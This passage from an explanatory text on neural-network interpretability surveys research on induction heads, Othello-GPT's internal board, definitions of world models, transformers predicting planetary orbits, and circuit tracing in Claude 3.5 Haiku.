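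In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did. But some heads scored highly on both measures, which made induction heads look more important than they were. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test, keeping the top function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it a lot.

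Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads on Olsson and colleagues' measure in all but the smallest models, though the gap narrowed as model size increased. So the 2022 results may well hold for predicting later tokens, but they do not show that induction heads explain few-shot learning in large models.

Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads started as induction heads. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. No head changed in the other direction. They suggested that induction might help models learn the more abstract mechanism.

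Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of idea in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by training a model with much less reward for copying. In their training texts, nearly a third of tokens completed a pair that had already occurred in the same passage. The researchers left the predictions of these tokens out of the loss, so training did not reward correct ones. The model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying at the point of comparison.

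They then tested both models on 34 tasks that require the model to supply the answer itself, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". The ordinary model got 20.6% right, and the one with less practice at copying got 19.5%. In some tasks, an example in the prompt happened to have the same answer as the question. When the researchers excluded those examples, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and the other rose to 22.1%.

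Both models were weak, and the second still had some induction heads, so a few may be needed for learning from examples. But the experiment makes it unlikely that models must become good at copying before they can learn other tasks this way.

### Copying meanings

It is hard to say exactly where copying ends. Elhage and colleagues mention heads in somewhat larger models that pick up the gender, number or tense of nearby words, so the model can choose a matching pronoun or verb. Olsson and colleagues found a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that could repeat random tokens and also matched words in an English sentence to their French and German translations.

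In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) separated two kinds of copying in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Token-level induction heads copy one token at a time, as in the Blix example. Concept-level induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word. If a model splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane", a token-level head attends to the next piece, while a concept-level head attends to "ane", where the model has gathered information about the whole word.

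The researchers gave the models lists of words to copy, translate or replace with synonyms or opposites. In Llama 2 7B, removing concept-level heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and opposites, but not at copying word for word. Removing token-level heads stopped the model from copying nonsense, but it could still translate. It could copy English words with either type of head removed, since the other type was enough. The separation was less clear in Pythia, the oldest of the four models.

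When Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 token-level heads in Llama 2 7B, the model paraphrased a sentence it had previously repeated exactly. After a similar change, Llama 3 8B rewrote a loop in a program as a single line with the same purpose. The researchers compare this to a form of dyslexia that led one patient to read "canary" as "parrot".

They also moved the output of concept-level heads from one prompt to another. The first prompt asked for a Spanish-to-Italian translation of "child", and the second asked for a Japanese-to-Chinese translation of a different word. The model then answered the second prompt with "child" in Chinese. Moving the output of function-vector heads instead changed the language but kept the meaning. The concept-level heads' output therefore carried something other than a string of characters into the second prompt.

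### Copying from the prompt and copying from training data

"Copying" can describe either how a model produces an answer or where the answer comes from. The model copies "Blix Tarrow" from the prompt, and the name need not appear anywhere in the training data. The model cannot copy "Cairo" from the prompt, so it has to get the answer from its weights, which hold the fact because of training.

The two sources can also conflict. Suppose a prompt states that the Golden Gate Bridge is in Paris and later repeats "The Golden Gate Bridge is in". Induction heads will favour "Paris", while the stored fact will favour "San Francisco". Both add to the same residual stream, so the answer depends on which contribution is stronger.

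If someone pastes a page of a novel into a prompt and the model repeats it, induction heads are enough to explain the result, and the weights may not contain the page. A test of whether Llama 3.1 70B has memorised *Harry Potter* therefore has to check whether the model can produce text that the prompt does not supply.

An answer can also come entirely from the prompt without being a copy. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests this with prompts that define endings for invented words, for instance "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The prompts also give examples, such as "zud-or-um" for one big "zud", and the model has to form the word for many big "wugs". Copying the endings of the closest example gives "wug-or-um", while applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak".

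Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Model size did not explain the difference, since the 12-billion-parameter Pythia copied and the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 applied the definitions.

Yang and colleagues also followed OLMo 2 7B through training, blocking its attention to different parts of the prompt to see which mattered most. At first, the ending in the closest example mattered most. Between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, the word "many" in the question became more important. But the model did not beat chance at choosing among four answers until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could not reliably write the correct form unaided until about 3.6 trillion.

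To test whether copying was keeping a model from applying the definitions, the researchers trained a smaller model so that ten of its copying heads almost stopped attending to the closest example's ending. It still never wrote the correct form. Models did learn to write correct forms when trained on documents that contained definitions of endings followed by requests for new combinations.

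## Othello-GPT and its internal board

The transcript of a board game lists the moves but not the positions they lead to. To continue the game legally, a reader has to work out where the pieces are. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested whether a transformer trained only on transcripts learns to do this. They used Othello, where induction heads don't help because players can't move to the same square twice in a game.

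In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more enemy discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, the four central squares. If Black, who moves first, opens with C5, the white disc on D5 lies between C5 and E5, so it turns black. White can then reply only on C4, C6 or E6.

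The model, Othello-GPT, starts with no information about the board or the rules. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, and the tokens don't indicate which squares are adjacent. The researchers trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. They trained both to predict the next move, not to win.

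### Legal moves without a lookup table

On new games, the top prediction of the version trained on random games was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. The rate was 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network.

The 20 million games contain about 1.2 billion moves. Othello-GPT has 25.3 million weights, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of the model's rule violations. With nearly 50 moves for every weight, the model has little room to store the games.

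Li and colleagues also tested directly whether the model relied on a lookup table. They trained a new copy on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5. Black has only four possible first moves, so this removed a quarter of the game tree. On ordinary test games, the new copy's error rate was 0.02%. Even if all its errors came from games that opened with C5, which make up about a quarter of the test, its error rate on positions from those games would be only about 0.08%. *Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes that a lookup table is implausible, since it would have had no entries for games that opened with C5.

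Li and colleagues mention a possible gap in this test. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so the training games probably included some positions from the missing part of the tree. But the model receives only moves, so this could help it only if it could recognise when two sequences lead to the same position. A more serious alternative is that the model may be using a collection of heuristics, since a rule about a few neighbouring squares works just as well after C5 as after any other opening.

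### Reading and editing the board

To look for a board inside the network, Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% on the trained network, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained one. Nonlinear probes, which were small networks with one hidden layer, had an error rate of 1.7% on the copy trained on random games and 9.4% on the copy trained on championship games, but stayed above 25% on the untrained network.

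This result does not settle whether the network computes the board, because a sufficiently powerful probe could read the moves from the activations and do that computation itself, using the rules of the game. The probe's failure on the untrained network counts against this explanation, because that network's activations also carry some information about the moves. But the trained network might store the moves in a form that is easier for the probe to use, without computing the board.

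Li and colleagues therefore picked a square and edited the activations in small steps until the probe classified that square as a different colour. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because those layers also receive unedited information from earlier moves and could restore the original colour.

In the example above, they might change D5 back to white after Black has opened with C5. White could then no longer reply on C6, but B5, D3 and F5 would become legal. No real game can reach this position, because opening with C5 always turns D5 black.

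The researchers tested 1,000 edits that produced positions reachable in a real game and 1,000 that produced unreachable ones. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. The model averaged 0.12 errors for reachable positions and 0.06 for unreachable ones. Without the edits, the averages would have been 2.68 and 2.59. The unreachable positions are better evidence against copying because no training game could have contained them.

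The same technique also identified which squares mattered for a prediction. In the copy trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. In the copy trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect of a model that predicts the moves of players who are trying to win.

### Mine and yours

Relabelling the discs removed much of the remaining doubt about the probe. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the current player and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of black or white. The best linear probe's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, higher than the nonlinear probe's 98.7% with the black and white labels.

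A little algebra explains why the labels matter so much. Let m be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let t be +1 when the current player is Black and −1 when it is White. The disc's colour is then

colour = m × t

where +1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can add m and t with different weights but cannot multiply them, so it can't recover the colour even if both are in the activations. A nonlinear probe can. The 2022 probe was therefore doing some of the work, but probably only this last conversion and not the whole game.

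The labels "mine" and "yours" also suit the task because both players follow the same rules. Some attention heads attend only to every second move, which separates one player's moves from the other's. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg cite probing for black and white as an example of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

A probe can achieve some accuracy without any information about which discs have changed colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimates that accuracy and uses it as a floor for judging the probes. The linear probe for black and white scored below the floor, so its accuracy is not evidence that the model computes captures. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 92% of the way from the floor to a perfect score.

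The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg replaced the gradual adjustment with one addition in each layer:

x′ = x + αp

Here x is the residual stream, p is the probe's direction for the desired state of a square, and α sets the strength of the edit. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Removing a disc left 0.02 errors on average.

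*MetaOthello* (2026) reports that linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" also work on models trained on variants of Othello, and that they work less accurately on models trained on more than one variant.

### A board made of narrow rules

A person would follow a game by updating the board after each move. Othello-GPT can't handle each move in a separate layer, because it has only eight layers and a game can have 60 moves, so it has to combine information about many moves at once.

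*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the model computes its internal board with many separate rules, each about a small part of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from this line of work. When a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one MLP unit marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. As stated, the rule doesn't depend on who owned those discs before the move, so it can't always be right, and other rules have to correct it.

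Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by trying to predict each MLP unit's activation with a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions. Each prediction used at most four questions, such as whether a certain square was empty or whether the last move had captured a certain disc. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 units. Many of these units respond when a particular line of discs makes a move legal.

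The model still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced the rule-like units with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the units.

They also tested whether individual rules worked as the trees described. The same move can be legal because of a diagonal in one position and a row in another. If a group of units detects the diagonal, disabling those units should lower the move's probability much more in the first position than in the second. For squares outside the central 16, disabling the units cut the move's probability by more than 90% in 34% of positions with the targeted pattern and in 8% of positions where a different pattern made the move legal.

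The rules are therefore real, but they explain only part of how the model works. In about two-thirds of the targeted positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the model must have supported it. A short decision tree was a poor fit for more than half the units in the sixth layer. Singh and colleagues also cite research on circuits that track changes of ownership across many moves and do not follow such rules.

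In Othello-GPT, a bag of heuristics and a world model describe different parts of one process. Early layers build up the board, partly with narrow rules, and later rules use it to find legal moves. Narrow rules can also be exact. A move to a corner can capture along three lines and take between one and six discs on each, so 18 patterns cover every way it can be legal. A model that had learned all 18 would always judge correctly whether a move to that corner was legal, without representing Othello's rule in general form.

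A commenter on the LessWrong post thinks Othello-GPT's method is plausibly close to the best its architecture allows. A transformer may need a separate copy of a general rule for each part of the board, so listing the patterns may be just as efficient. The result fits Freeborn's account of understanding as fragments that each work locally.

The model also shows signs of using shortcuts. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that, from about the 30th move, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and increasingly often towards the end of the game. By then most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. But editing the model's internal board still changed its predictions in these positions, leaving an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without an edit. The model therefore seems to use the board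 and the shortcuts together.

### Seven more models

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello. When trained on the full set of random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2,000 games, the error rates ranged from 34% to 77%. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the models worse at Othello, especially when they had few games to learn from.

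Yuan and Søgaard also report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding". They explain this as the ability of a model trained on moves to identify the right board positions, but they measured the similarity between two models' activations on the same games. They learned a linear map from one set of activations to the other and calculated how closely the directions matched. In the unsupervised version, the procedure learned the map without being told which activations belonged together. The similarities ranged from 72.6% to 97.2%.

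These scores show that different models represent the games in similar ways, but the method does not decode the state of any square from those representations. Two models could also match because they share the same mistakes. The researchers compared models trained on 20,000 games, which made illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time on random games. In the researchers' examples, the square whose representation was closest to that of the predicted move was next to it on the board. This is more direct evidence of a board and suggests that the models had learned some of the layout.

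Yuan and Søgaard present their results as a counterexample to Bender and Koller's argument about form and meaning. Othello-GPT is a stronger candidate than the similarity scores, since it represents something that never appears in its training data. But Bender and Koller's argument was about what speakers intend to communicate, and a list of random moves communicates nothing. Othello-GPT therefore doesn't refute their argument about language, though it does refute the broader idea that training on sequences can only produce statistics about sequences.

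### A definition of "world model"

Disputes about world models often turn on what the term means. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, proposed a definition that researchers can test. It has the following parts:

| Symbol | General meaning | In Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| W | the world | games of Othello |
| α | the process that turns the world into data | writing down the moves |
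| X | the network's input | the list of moves |
| f₁ | the first part of the network | the layers before the probe |
| Z | the activations at that point | the residual stream |
| g | a simple map from activations to the world model | the linear probe |
| M | the world model | each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" |
| φ | a simple map from the world to the world model | looking at the board |

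The activations contain a world model if, for every state w of the world,

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

A person can describe the board by looking at it, or by running a record of the moves through the network and reading the probe. The two descriptions have to agree, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept approximate agreement because real networks make mistakes.

Both maps have to be simple. Otherwise g could be any function, and researchers could define φ as whatever made the equation true. As in Block's argument, good performance is not enough, because a program that played noughts and crosses by looking up every position would not have a model of the game.

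Three further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" if no equally simple map can produce it directly from the input. A linear map from the moves can identify the empty squares, since discs never leave the board, but it can't track captures. The comparison with the floor in *How High Is 0.6?* supports this condition.

An internal model is "emergent" if no equally simple map can produce it from the network's output. Othello-GPT's board model meets this condition too, because the network outputs probabilities for the next move, and different boards can have the same legal moves.

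Finally, it is "causal" if it affects the output in a predictable way, which the edits demonstrate. In the strictest version of this condition, the world model determines the output completely:

φ₂(g(z)) = f₂(z)

Here z is the activations, f₂ is the rest of the network, and φ₂ maps the world model to the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest that the modular addition network may meet this standard. The board determines the legal moves, so Othello-GPT could in principle meet the standard. But its late-game shortcuts suggest that it does not always rely on the board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that such a world model only partly explains a network's behaviour.

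So Othello-GPT has, to a good approximation, a learned, emergent and causal world model. This claim is modest because the definition covers only the current state of the world, not the ability to simulate what would happen next or use the board for a new task. The next section discusses those abilities.

### Maps that can match anything

The requirement that the maps be simple is essential. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined a common intervention for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, change one variable, translate the result back, and check the output.

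Sutter and colleagues proved that if the translation can be any reversible function, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- Some setting of each layer's activations can produce each possible output.
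- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The first four are reasonable for many language models, though the second and third can fail. The proof works because a layer that keeps all the information about the input allows the translation to compute the algorithm itself, then produce whatever activations lead to the right output. A perfect match would therefore be no evidence of how the network normally works.

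The problem also arises in practice, even when the network can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, where the model has to name the person who receives something. They tested an algorithm that checks the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear translation, the algorithm matched untrained language models with random weights in 100% of tests.

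Two findings suggest how to avoid such false matches. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success rose roughly as the model improved at the task. The nonlinear translation failed on names that were not in its training data.

Because the probe is linear, the Othello result withstands the objection that the probe itself computes the board. For each possible state of a square, it computes one weighted sum of the 512 numbers in the residual stream. It can't work out a sequence of captures this way, so the network must have done most of that work already. The probe also had to succeed on 1,000 games it had not been trained on, and adding the same direction to the residual stream had to change how the network treated a square in many different positions. The nonlinear probe of 2022 was less open to this objection than the translations in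 Sutter and colleagues' experiments, since it was small and did badly on untrained networks, but a linear probe can compute much less by itself.

Linearity is still an assumption about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues favour it in their language experiment but say they cannot justify it formally. Even their linear translations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so the translations may have learned part of the task. The assumption can also lead researchers to miss a representation. In 2022, linear probes for black and white failed to find a board that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" later read almost perfectly.

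## A model that predicts orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use what they have learned for new tasks. In their main example, they asked whether a transformer that predicts planets' positions had also learned the law that governs the planets' motion.

Astronomers had the predictions long before they had the law. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This predicted positions very accurately, but it did not explain the ellipses or help with other problems. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from general laws, including one for the force between two bodies:

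F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong.

### Good predictions, wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of either a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins about two million kilometres wide and treated the bins as tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position.

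The researchers tested the model on solar systems that were not in the training data. The table shows the mean squared errors of the model and two simple methods.

| Prediction | 1 step ahead | 5 steps ahead | 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orbit's average position | 0.075 | 0.055 | 0.14 |
| The last known position | 0.00012 | 0.00014 | 0.040 |
| The transformer's prediction | 0.000000019 | 0.000000016 | 0.000037 |

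The transformer clearly generalised to new orbits. Even when predicting 100 steps ahead, its error was about a thousand times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) to predict forces. They gave it 1% of the true forces along the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

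They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression to find the law its answers implied. Symbolic regression is a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The researchers ran it on five samples of predictions, which they called galaxies:

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
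| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of the five formulas contains both masses and the distance, and three leave out the distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the samples were random selections from the same test set, and the search always returns some formula, built from a short list of operations that includes sine and cosine. The results may mean only that no short formula describes the model's predictions.

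The task itself was solvable. The researchers gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities and had it predict each force from the two most similar cases it knew. Symbolic regression on its predictions found Newton's law in all five samples.

This program had an advantage over the transformer, because a planet's path around a much heavier sun reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass. To compensate, the researchers included two true forces from each test system in the transformer's fine-tuning data, leaving only the effect of distance to infer. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal the masses. The formula was then m₁/eʳ, which correctly shrinks with distance but is still not Newton's law.

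### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of many quantities that depend on the state of a solar system, so Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test of a model's inductive bias, the kinds of rule it tends to infer from little data. They fine-tuned the model on many small datasets, each about a different invented property that depends only on the state. If the model has learned to represent its inputs in terms of that state, its predictions of each property for new inputs should also depend on the state.

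The simplest case is a line with a few positions. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* reports that Vafa compares this case to a frog that calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves along a row of lily pads. The input is the list of calls, and the state is the pad where the frog ends up. For each small dataset, the researchers give every pad a random label, 0 or 1, and train the model on some labelled lists. They then look at its predictions for other lists.

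Two measures summarise the predictions. If m(x) is the prediction for input x and φ(x) is its state, they are:

R-IB = probability that m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′)

D-IB = probability that m(x) ≠ m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

R-IB measures whether inputs in the same state get the same prediction, and D-IB measures whether inputs in different states get different predictions. Suppose there are two pads, the frog starts on pad 1, and the labels are 0 for pad 1 and 1 for pad 2. The table shows how three models might label four lists of calls.

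| Calls | Final pad | Model that tracks the pad | Model that looks for "right" | Model that always answers 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| stay, right | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| right, left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **R-IB** | | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **D-IB** | | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The model that looks for "right" gives the same answer to the first two lists but different answers to the last two, so its R-IB is one out of two. Four pairs of lists end on different pads, and the model gives different answers to the two lists in two of those pairs. The last model gets a perfect R-IB by ignoring its input, which is why both measures are necessary.

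With random labels, two pads often get the same label by chance, so even a perfect model could not reach a D-IB of 1 across many datasets. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both measures so that 1 means perfect and 0 means no better than an uninformative model.

A solar system's state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Because these vary continuously, the researchers used a version of the probe that checks whether similar states get similar predictions. Across 100 small datasets, the orbit model often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

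### Lily pads and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues also trained five kinds of network on the lily pads and on Othello. With five pads, every network's top prediction was always a legal move, but the transformer scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. An LSTM, an older design that reads its input in order and keeps a running memory, scored higher, with 0.78 and 0.92. All the networks did well with very few pads and worse as the number increased.

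In Othello, the networks' top predictions were legal moves more than 99% of the time. But the transformer was no more likely to respond the same way to two move sequences that reach the same board than a transformer with no Othello training before the small datasets (R-IB of 0.70 compared with 0.71). Learning to play legally had also made it worse at telling different boards apart (D-IB of 0.62 compared with 0.84).

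The networks were worse at distinguishing boards that allow the same next moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of such boards and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves, and the other four networks showed the same gap. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to write out the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. This makes sense for a network trained only to predict the next move, since distinguishing boards that allow the same moves doesn't improve its predictions.

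This result is compatible with linear probes reading the board almost perfectly from inside Othello-GPT, because a model can represent every square without using the whole board to learn an arbitrary new property. The labels in this test were especially arbitrary, since changing a single disc could change a board's label. Training on Othello helped considerably with more natural questions. After fine-tuning, the transformer correctly judged whether black or white had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had not first learned Othello. Networks that scored better on the test also tended to do better on questions like this, though a comparison of five networks is weak evidence for a general link.

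### General language models

Vafa and colleagues gave a smaller version of the force task to three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet and told them that it was orbiting a sun at the origin. They also gave the strength of the force at ten of those positions, without saying that these numbers were forces, and asked the models to fill in the other 440.

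Someone who recognised the inverse-square law would need only one of the ten values, because the masses are constant and the force multiplied by r² is therefore the same everywhere on the orbit. The models' training texts contain a great deal about gravity, yet most of their answers were poor. Mancoridis and colleagues similarly found that models can define a concept but fail to use it. The orbit test was small, however, with only five solar systems.

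*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 newer models on invented laws of motion, which the models could not simply recall. The models ran experiments in 22 simulated worlds, then submitted an explanation of each world's law and a program to predict how new particles would move. A model passed a world only if both were good. The best models passed about half the worlds and consistently failed where they had to discover something hidden, such as an invisible kind of particle. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations.

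### The 2026 reply

The orbit model's failure may reflect a limitation of transformers, or only how Vafa and colleagues trained this one. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the problem came from the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts with a random vector, so the vectors of neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than those of bins on opposite sides of the solar system. The model has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

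Liu and colleagues used a linear probe on the trained model's vectors and found that they encoded position only roughly. The probe explained 86% of the variation in the true coordinates, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A model without accurate distances will struggle to calculate a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the missing detail could be stored in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The model's accurate predictions also suggest that it had some way of using neighbouring bins.

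In a simpler experiment with waves in one dimension, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the amount of training data D and the number of bins V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

R² is the share of variation that the probe explains, so a smaller result means a better map. According to this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer bins therefore helps but makes the positions less precise.

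The alternative is to give the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that build up when the model uses its own predictions as input, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the earlier positions during training, so the model learned to cope with imperfect input. With a suitable amount of noise, models using ordinary numbers predicted better than those using bins, whatever the amount of training data.

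### Kepler or Newton

Liu and colleagues then used linear probes to find out what these models had learned. They trained the models on a single planet orbiting a fixed sun and varied how many past positions each model took as input.

| Past positions visible | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

When given 100 positions, the model represented the lengths and direction of the ellipse almost perfectly, as Kepler's method would require, but it represented the force instead when given only two.

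Two positions are enough for Newton's method because together they show where the planet is and how it is moving. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. For example, a planet now at (1, 0) that was at (0.98, −0.20) one step earlier would go on to (1.02, 0.20) without gravity. In the units that Liu and colleagues use, the acceleration at this distance is 1 and the time step is 0.2, so gravity moves the planet 0.04 towards the sun. It arrives at (0.98, 0.20), which is on its circular orbit.

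The probe results also call for some caution because, by the formula, the acceleration is roughly a weighted sum of three positions. A linear probe might therefore find the acceleration's direction and size along each axis in any network that holds those positions, even one that never calculates a force. However, the probe read the overall strength of the force just as well, and that is not a weighted sum of positions. Liu and colleagues did not change the representation to check that the model uses it, and they did not repeat the fine-tuning on forces. The sun's mass was the same in every orbit, so their model had to learn only how force depends on position.

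Even so, their results make it hard to blame transformers in general for the 2025 failure. The training set-up made a large difference, and it can do so even with the original bins. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins and fine-tuned their models on 25 true forces per orbit. They scored the predicted directions by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force, which is 1 for a perfect match. An ordinary model averaged 0.337. A model that used positions relative to the star, with an extra training objective about how each body's representation changes over time, averaged 0.544. A cosine of 0.544 still corresponds to an error of about 57 degrees, and each model was trained only once.

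Liu and colleagues could not have told from prediction accuracy alone which of their models had learned the force. The models that saw more past positions and represented ellipses made more accurate long-range predictions, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. None of the models was copying stored orbits, and fitting an ellipse is a general rule that works for any planet around a single star. But it is a heuristic because it fails when the orbit is not an ellipse, for example when two stars pull on the planet. Liu and colleagues expect a model based on forces to predict such unfamiliar cases better, though they did not test this.

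## Addition and two-step questions in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers found a representation of the board inside Othello-GPT because they knew to look for one. A general language model can answer questions on many subjects, and nobody has a list of what it might represent while answering them. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method that doesn't need such a list. It starts from a single answer and traces back what contributed to it. They applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Two of their cases, an addition and a question about a state capital, are simple enough that we can say exactly what copying the answer would involve.

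### Tracing an answer backwards

A single unit in the model often responds to many unrelated things, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million units, called features. Training penalised the transcoder for using many features at once, so only about 235 are active on an average token. As a result, many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Texas, and researchers can label them by reading the texts that activate them most. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP output at that layer and every later one.

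Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model that is easier to read than the original but less accurate. For a smaller 18-layer test model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of a set of prompts that the original got right without being very confident. For Haiku, the transcoder imitated the MLPs with a normalised error of 21.7%, where 0 would be perfect.

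To study one prompt, the researchers fill these gaps. They add back the difference between each real MLP output and its imitation as an "error node", which they can't interpret. They also hold the attention weights at their values from the original model's run on the prompt. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

Fixing the attention also simplifies the arithmetic. The input to a feature t is now a sum over the earlier features s:

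input to t = Σ (activation of s × weight from s to t)

Error nodes and the prompt's tokens add to this sum in the same way, and t becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Each term is one arrow in the attribution graph, so a researcher can start at the answer and follow the largest contributions back to the prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph, removing about nine-tenths of the nodes while losing only about 20% of the behaviour explained. They then group features with similar roles by hand.

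The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers suppress or activate groups of features in Haiku itself and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues recorded when each feature was active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that Haiku divides the problem into parts instead of using a lookup table, which would need a separate entry for every sum, such as one linking 36 + 59 to 95.

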